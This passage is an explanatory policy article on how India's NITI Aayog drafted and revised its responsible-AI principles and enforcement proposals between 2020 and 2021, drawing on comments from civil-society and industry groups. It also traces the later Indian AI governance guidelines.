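Under the principle of privacy and security, AI should protect the data used to train it, and only authorised people should have access to that data. The principle is narrow because it does not mention the data of people assessed by a finished system, such as passers-by scanned by facial recognition, or address whether anyone should have collected the data at all.

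Kakkar and Singh wanted the government's use of AI to meet the test from the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment, K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India, which requires any intrusion on privacy to have a basis in law, a legitimate aim and means proportionate to that aim. One of the judges added procedural safeguards against abuse. Kakkar and Singh also proposed a system for organisations to share information about failures. SFLC.in complained that the draft did not explain how its principles would coexist with those of data protection. The 2021 definition does not mention consent or limits on how an organisation may reuse data.

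The transparency principle requires developers to record how a system works and open it to outside audit "to the extent possible". It does not give individuals a right to an explanation. NITI Aayog wrote that the Supreme Court considers transparency critical even for private institutions, but cited no case.

Here Kakkar and Singh recommended model cards, short documents that report how a model performed in tests and what it is suitable for. The re-posted draft does not mention them, but the 2021 document describes them in an appendix. The comment may have contributed to this addition, but Google, which developed model cards, was also one of NITI Aayog's expert contributors.

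The 2021 definition of accountability makes everyone involved in designing, developing and deploying a system responsible for their own actions. They should assess its likely impact, arrange audits and provide a way to complain. As Mohandas and colleagues had asked, the definition places accountability on people and organisations as well as on systems. However, it does not specify how to divide responsibility when several of them contribute to the same harm, which was the problem NITI Aayog had originally identified. Kakkar and Singh divided accountability into stages before, during and after deployment, and suggested an AI ombudsperson or a guided complaints process similar to a Right to Information request.

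### Social harmony

As NITI Aayog worded it in 2021, the seventh principle is that AI should encourage positive human values and must not upset harmony within communities "in any way". NITI Aayog did not define positive human values, and none of the constitutional provisions it listed mentions harmony. The closest provision is Article 51A, which makes promoting harmony a duty of citizens. Kakkar and Singh named the principle in their summary but did not discuss it with the others.

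Protecting harmony often protects rights too, as in the draft's example of hate speech in Myanmar, but the two can conflict. Suppose a couple from different castes ask a government chatbot how to register their marriage, in a district where many families oppose such marriages. A correct answer might upset relations between the two communities, and the words "in any way" would give the agency running the chatbot a reason to withhold that answer.

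Constitutional morality leads to the opposite answer. The judges in Navtej Johar did not ask whether decriminalising gay sex would disturb anyone's neighbours. If the Constitution's values override social attitudes, the couple should get their information, and the principle can only forbid disturbances that threaten people's rights, such as incitement to violence. That reading fits NITI Aayog's broader argument, but the definition of the seventh principle does not include it, so an official could cite the principle to suppress an unpopular minority's speech and ignore the doctrine behind it.

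### From avoiding harm to enabling rights

Mohandas and colleagues welcomed the constitutional basis more warmly than anything else in the draft. They called it the first policy document of its kind to refer to the Constitution and fundamental rights, and said earlier ones had paid "lip service" to vaguer notions such as ethical AI. They also thought it could set India apart from countries with a more authoritarian approach to technology. They saw the next task as working out what the framework meant for specific uses.

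They objected, however, to the principle of "AI not causing harm", which they cited from slide 29. They considered avoiding harm necessary but too limited, and wanted principles that also reflected equity, empowerment, agency, openness and human rights. They also wanted systems that enable fundamental rights without forcing people into trade-offs, such as giving up privacy to receive social protection.

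For example, a welfare office might require a face scan before handing out food rations. If the scanner works well and the data stay secure, the office could argue that the scan harms nobody and benefits many. But under the standard Mohandas and colleagues proposed, the office would also have to offer another way to collect the rations.

The wording of the underlying principle went through these versions:

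| Source | Underlying principle |
|---|---|
| July 2020 draft, as Mohandas and colleagues describe it | AI "not causing harm" |
| Re-posted draft, November 2020 | Ensuring that AI is "used beneficially" |
| Mohandas and colleagues' request, August 2020 | AI "designed in a manner to enable fundamental rights" |
| February 2021 document | AI "designed in a manner that enables fundamental rights" |

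The first change is uncertain, because NITI Aayog may have revised the slide between July and November, or Mohandas and colleagues may have been paraphrasing. The later change is much clearer, and the 2021 wording is so close to their request that NITI Aayog probably took it from their comments. The World Economic Forum had already written in August 2020 that the principles rested on fundamental rights, but its article does not contain this phrase.

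NITI Aayog did not make a corresponding change to the definitions. These definitions mostly state what AI should not do or which safeguards developers should provide, and none mentions agency, empowerment or trade-offs between rights. SFLC.in had also complained that the draft did not set out the rights available to citizens. The 2021 list of constitutional provisions partly addresses this complaint, but does not explain how someone could use those rights against an AI system.

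## How the principles were to be enforced

NITI Aayog never proposed a regulator for AI. Across its drafts it relied on five tools:

- A national body would keep the principles up to date and advise others on them.
- Sector regulators, such as the central bank, would write and enforce rules for AI in their own fields.
- Ethical committees would review individual AI systems inside an institution.
- Self-assessment would have project teams check their own work against a list.
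- Self-regulation would leave companies to adopt standards voluntarily.

Only the sector regulators already had legal powers.

### The July 2020 draft and its self-assessment guide

In the re-posted draft, NITI Aayog recommended that a research institution manage the principles, but did not name one. The institution would need experts in technology, law, policy and the relevant sectors. It would revise the principles as new harms appeared and guide the bodies that write standards and regulations. The draft also mentions, without giving details, guidelines for each sector and separate mechanisms for different kinds of institution. Tanvi and Prakash list these kinds as public bodies, private companies and research institutes.

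The most practical part is an appendix, the self-assessment guide, which takes a team through a project stage by stage.

| Stage | Some of the team's tasks |
|---|---|
| Problem scoping | Estimate the "degree of harm" with social scientists; set up a complaints procedure; set goals for fairness and explainability |
| Data collection | Find the rules that apply; record sources; check whether the data represent the population |
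| Data labelling | Allow for bias among the people who label the data |
| Data processing | Use only relevant data; mask personal details |
| Training | Build in the fairness goals; make sure the model does not memorise sensitive data |
| Evaluation | Compare error rates between population groups; try inputs designed to cause mistakes |
| Deployment | Make the complaints procedure easy to reach; watch for feedback loops |
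| Ongoing | Track performance and fairness; let outsiders examine the system |

The guide covers complaints at the planning stage, before any data is collected. This is sensible because a team that waits until launch to consider them may have kept no record of how the system reached a decision. But the guide has no scale for the degree of harm and doesn't require the team to show its answers to anyone outside. The slides label this version "abridged". In the February 2021 document, NITI Aayog included the guide as a six-page first appendix and left enforcement to Part 2.

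### The slides that moved

CIS discussed slides on grievance redressal, ethics teaching and ethical committees that are missing from the re-posted draft. News reports from the time confirm that at least the teaching proposal was in the July draft. India TV's *AI expected to boost India's annual growth by 1.3 per cent* quotes the July draft's statement that the government may "introduce ethics of AI into the university curriculum", and IndiaAI, a government portal, reported the same proposal.

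The November draft has four slides on the duties and membership of ethical committees, the same number that CIS cited, so NITI Aayog almost certainly moved them there when it made enforcement a separate paper. The re-posted draft still mentions grievance redressal in its self-assessment guide.

Mohandas and colleagues found ethics too narrow a basis for teaching. They wanted students to learn some constitutional law, empirical research methods and international human rights norms. They liked the idea of ethical committees but wanted NITI Aayog to settle how these would fit in with existing regulators, and which level of government they would belong to, before it finalised the policy.

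Mohandas and colleagues' most detailed request concerned private companies that carry out public functions. They wanted contracts with these companies to specify who is liable and what audits will take place, and to warn that the source code might have to become public if someone challenges the algorithm in court. They thought this would help the companies too, by showing them their obligations in advance. They also wanted the moratorium on high-risk uses, including policing and the courts. SFLC.in complained that the draft named no remedy or grievance procedure for people harmed by an AI system.

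NITI Aayog was still discussing with experts where self-certification should end and regulation begin. In August 2020 the World Economic Forum wrote that self-certification was useful but could not replace "a more direct approach".

### The November 2020 draft

NITI Aayog released its draft on enforcement on 18 November 2020. It first asked for comments by 15 December, then extended the deadline to 15 January 2021.

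In place of the research institution, NITI Aayog proposed a Council for Ethics and Technology with seven roles:

1. Manage and update the principles
2. Research the technical, legal, policy and social issues
3. Clarify what counts as responsible behaviour, through standards and guidelines
4. Widen access to tools for responsible AI
5. Educate officials, companies, students and the public
6. Coordinate the sector regulators and find gaps between their policies
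7. Represent India and other emerging economies in international discussions

Although described in the slides as an "oversight body", the Council would only advise, because NITI Aayog thought existing regulators were best placed to enforce rules. It was modelled on advisory bodies in the United Kingdom and Singapore. Its members would come from computer science, law, the humanities and social sciences, civil society, industry and standards organisations. The Council would have influence mainly through public purchasing, where the government could make the Council's standards mandatory.

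A public body buying an AI system could set up an ethical committee to follow the system through procurement, development and operation. The committee would weigh potential harm against benefits, recommend whether to approve the system and decide whether it needed an outside audit. It would also make sure that people could afford to challenge the system's decisions and that employees who reported unethical practices were protected. It would have to document every review.

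The model committee has a chairperson, a secretary from inside the institution, a data scientist, a sector expert, a lawyer, a social scientist or ethicist, and someone from the "stakeholder community", whom NITI Aayog described as representing users. CIS had already pointed out that the word "users" is a problem, because the user of a facial recognition system is a police officer.

For private companies, NITI Aayog preferred voluntary self-regulation, arguing that India lagged in private investment in AI and that nobody yet fully understood the local risks. The exception was high-risk uses, defined as those that could cause "significant harm to individuals". This definition leaves out harm to society at large, such as propaganda, which NITI Aayog had treated as a serious risk in July. The Council and regulators would identify the high-risk uses, and companies would then have to show, by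 self-declaration or independent audit, that they met the guidelines. NITI Aayog asked the public to help identify these uses.

### What the commenters wanted

BSA asked NITI Aayog to stop using the word "enforcement" because the word suggested a regulator. BSA supported the advisory Council and the risk-based approach, but wanted procurement guidelines only for high-risk uses. It opposed a preference for Indian products, separate Indian standards and compulsory data sharing.

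NASSCOM initially told its members to consider whether a new body was necessary. It arranged a meeting between NITI Aayog and industry leaders on 9 December and sent its feedback on 15 December. NASSCOM says it suggested the five-level risk system developed by Germany's Data Ethics Commission. It also warned that India needed more people qualified to audit high-risk systems, and wanted the Council to work on this.

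The digital rights groups wanted firmer rules. SFLC.in's *Our Comments on "Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIForAll"* argued that the Council would operate in a "regulatory vacuum" without a law behind it. The draft still offered no remedies, and it did not explain how the Council's work would overlap with the work of the central bank, the securities regulator or the proposed data protection authority. The Internet Freedom Foundation asked for concrete overarching principles, strong regulation of private companies and risk-based restrictions on some uses of AI. It also commented on the extent of the Council's role.

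### What the August 2021 document kept and dropped

| Tool | November 2020 draft | August 2021 document |
|---|---|---|
| National body | Advisory Council | Kept, with more kinds of expert |
| Sector regulators | Enforce; the Council coordinates | Kept "for the time being" |
| Ethical committee | Model duties and membership | An optional expert committee; no model |
| Self-assessment | No guide | One option for companies |
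| Low-risk private uses | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| High-risk private uses | Compulsory, with self-declaration or audit | Government "may" make responsible practices compulsory; no method of checking |

The title changed from "Enforcement Mechanisms" to "Operationalizing Principles". BSA's request may have contributed, but the Forum was already using the word "operationalization" in August 2020. The 2021 text still includes a promise of "mechanisms for enforcement" in one sentence.

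NASSCOM probably had more influence. The November slides do not mention Germany, but in August 2021 Satish and Syal reproduced the German risk pyramid in an appendix. They borrowed, almost word for word, its central rule that the greater the potential for harm, the stricter the requirements, but they did not adopt its five levels. Low-risk uses would have as little regulation as possible. Where the risk was unclear, the government would try systems out in sandboxes, which are controlled trials under close monitoring. NASSCOM's request about auditors had no visible effect.

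The document did not adopt BSA's position on procurement. In the introduction, Amitabh Kant recommended responsible AI practices for "any public-sector procurement of AI systems", regardless of risk. The document also says that Indian standards should depend primarily on Indian conditions, with international standards used when the goals are the same. Neither it nor the November draft proposed a preference for Indian suppliers.

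The Council gained experts on the environment, national security and cybersecurity. It would also help the states form their own committees and keep their policies consistent. Some states were already ahead. Tamil Nadu, for example, had issued a policy in 2020 with a scorecard for evaluating AI systems before their launch. In response to concerns about overlap, NITI Aayog said the Council should complement the regulators and not become another layer of supervision, but it did not explain what would happen if they disagreed. Although it had called in November for dedicated resources for each role, it also did not say who would appoint the members, who would pay for the Council or when the Council would start work.

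The biggest loss was the ethical committee proposed in November. NITI Aayog warned that procurement checks could cause delays or become a routine way of issuing clearances. It suggested that complex projects might have an expert committee, but did not provide for a seat for the people affected, a duty to record reviews or protection for whistleblowers. The November committee was also the only body with a specific duty to make sure that complaints procedures worked. The 2021 document recommended campaigns to tell people about their rights and grievance redressal, but these help only if a working procedure exists, so SFLC.in's main objection still applied.

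NITI Aayog partly answered CIS on private partners by saying that procurement documents must address liability for uses of AI that violate the principles, but these documents need not cover audits or source code. NITI Aayog's document describes the European Commission's April 2021 proposal to ban a few uses of AI, but proposes no ban or moratorium for India. On policing, it reports that the Karnataka High Court had discussed using facial recognition to find missing people, and says that the law of evidence may need to change to cover predictive policing.

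NITI Aayog also softened its proposals for researchers. In November it had suggested that government funding could depend on an institution's adherence to responsible AI structures. By August it wanted the government only to "consider requiring" a statement of a project's likely impact. It kept and expanded its proposals on teaching. These now included ethics lessons from secondary school onwards and attention to social as well as technical questions, but not the constitutional law that CIS had asked for.

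### A public purchase, step by step

Suppose a state welfare department wants to buy software that flags doubtful claims for widows' pensions. Under the November draft, the purchase might go like this:

1. The department sets up an ethical committee, which includes a data scientist, a lawyer and a widow who receives the pension.
2. Officials write the tender using the Council's model document, which covers risks, liability and intellectual property.
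3. The committee compares the harm of stopping a genuine pension with the money saved by catching fraud. It asks for an outside audit and recommends approval on condition that an official checks every flag.
4. During testing, the vendor finds that the software often flags women whose names have different spellings in two databases. The committee records the risk and the vendor's solution.
5. Once the software is in use, the committee checks that a widow who loses her pension can complain easily and cheaply.

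The August 2021 document strengthens the second step, because the government would require responsible AI practices from the vendor and the tender would have to address liability. It makes the first step optional, and any committee might consist entirely of experts. The department could still order an audit, test for errors and set up a complaints office, but no committee would have to make sure it did. The Council could not stop the purchase under either version.

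### What came of the proposals

The government does not appear to have created the Council. NITI Aayog instead continued the series in November 2022 with a discussion paper on facial recognition, *Responsible AI for All* (2022). It asked for comments by the end of that month. Analytics Drift reported that the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, one of the few outside organisations involved since the beginning, collaborated on the paper. The paper applied the principles to DigiYatra, a programme that lets passengers pass through airport checks with a face scan. In 2020, CIS had called for this kind of work on specific uses.

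The electronics ministry then took over leadership on AI policy, and the Observer Research Foundation's *Pivotal regulatory considerations for AIforAll* calls it "the nodal agency". According to the Centre for Internet and Society, the ministry formed a subcommittee on AI governance in November 2023, which published its report in January 2025. The Press Information Bureau says the ministry appointed another committee in July 2025 to draft a framework, and the India AI Governance Guidelines followed that November.

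The guidelines have seven principles, called "sutras": Trust; People First; Innovation over Restraint; Fairness and Equity; Accountability; Understandable by Design; and Safety, Resilience and Sustainability. Several correspond to NITI Aayog's principles under other names, but privacy and social harmony no longer have principles of their own. "Innovation over Restraint" is a departure, because NITI Aayog had always described innovation and protection as things to balance. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2026) considers the guidelines to have superseded NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy, although the government has not formally said so.

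The guidelines also propose dividing the work that NITI Aayog had planned for the Council among three bodies: an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across government, a committee of experts to advise it, and an AI Safety Institute for research and testing. Government bodies would be in charge of coordination, whereas NITI Aayog had wanted an independent council that included civil society.

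The approach to enforcement changed much less. Devdiscourse's *Nasscom Applauds India's AI Governance Guidelines for Innovation-Centric Approach* reports that sector regulators will lead, with voluntary measures, graded liability and a system for reporting incidents without punishment. The February 2026 rules on synthetic content are stricter, but they do not create a committee to review public purchases. The welfare department in the example could therefore still buy its software without such a review.
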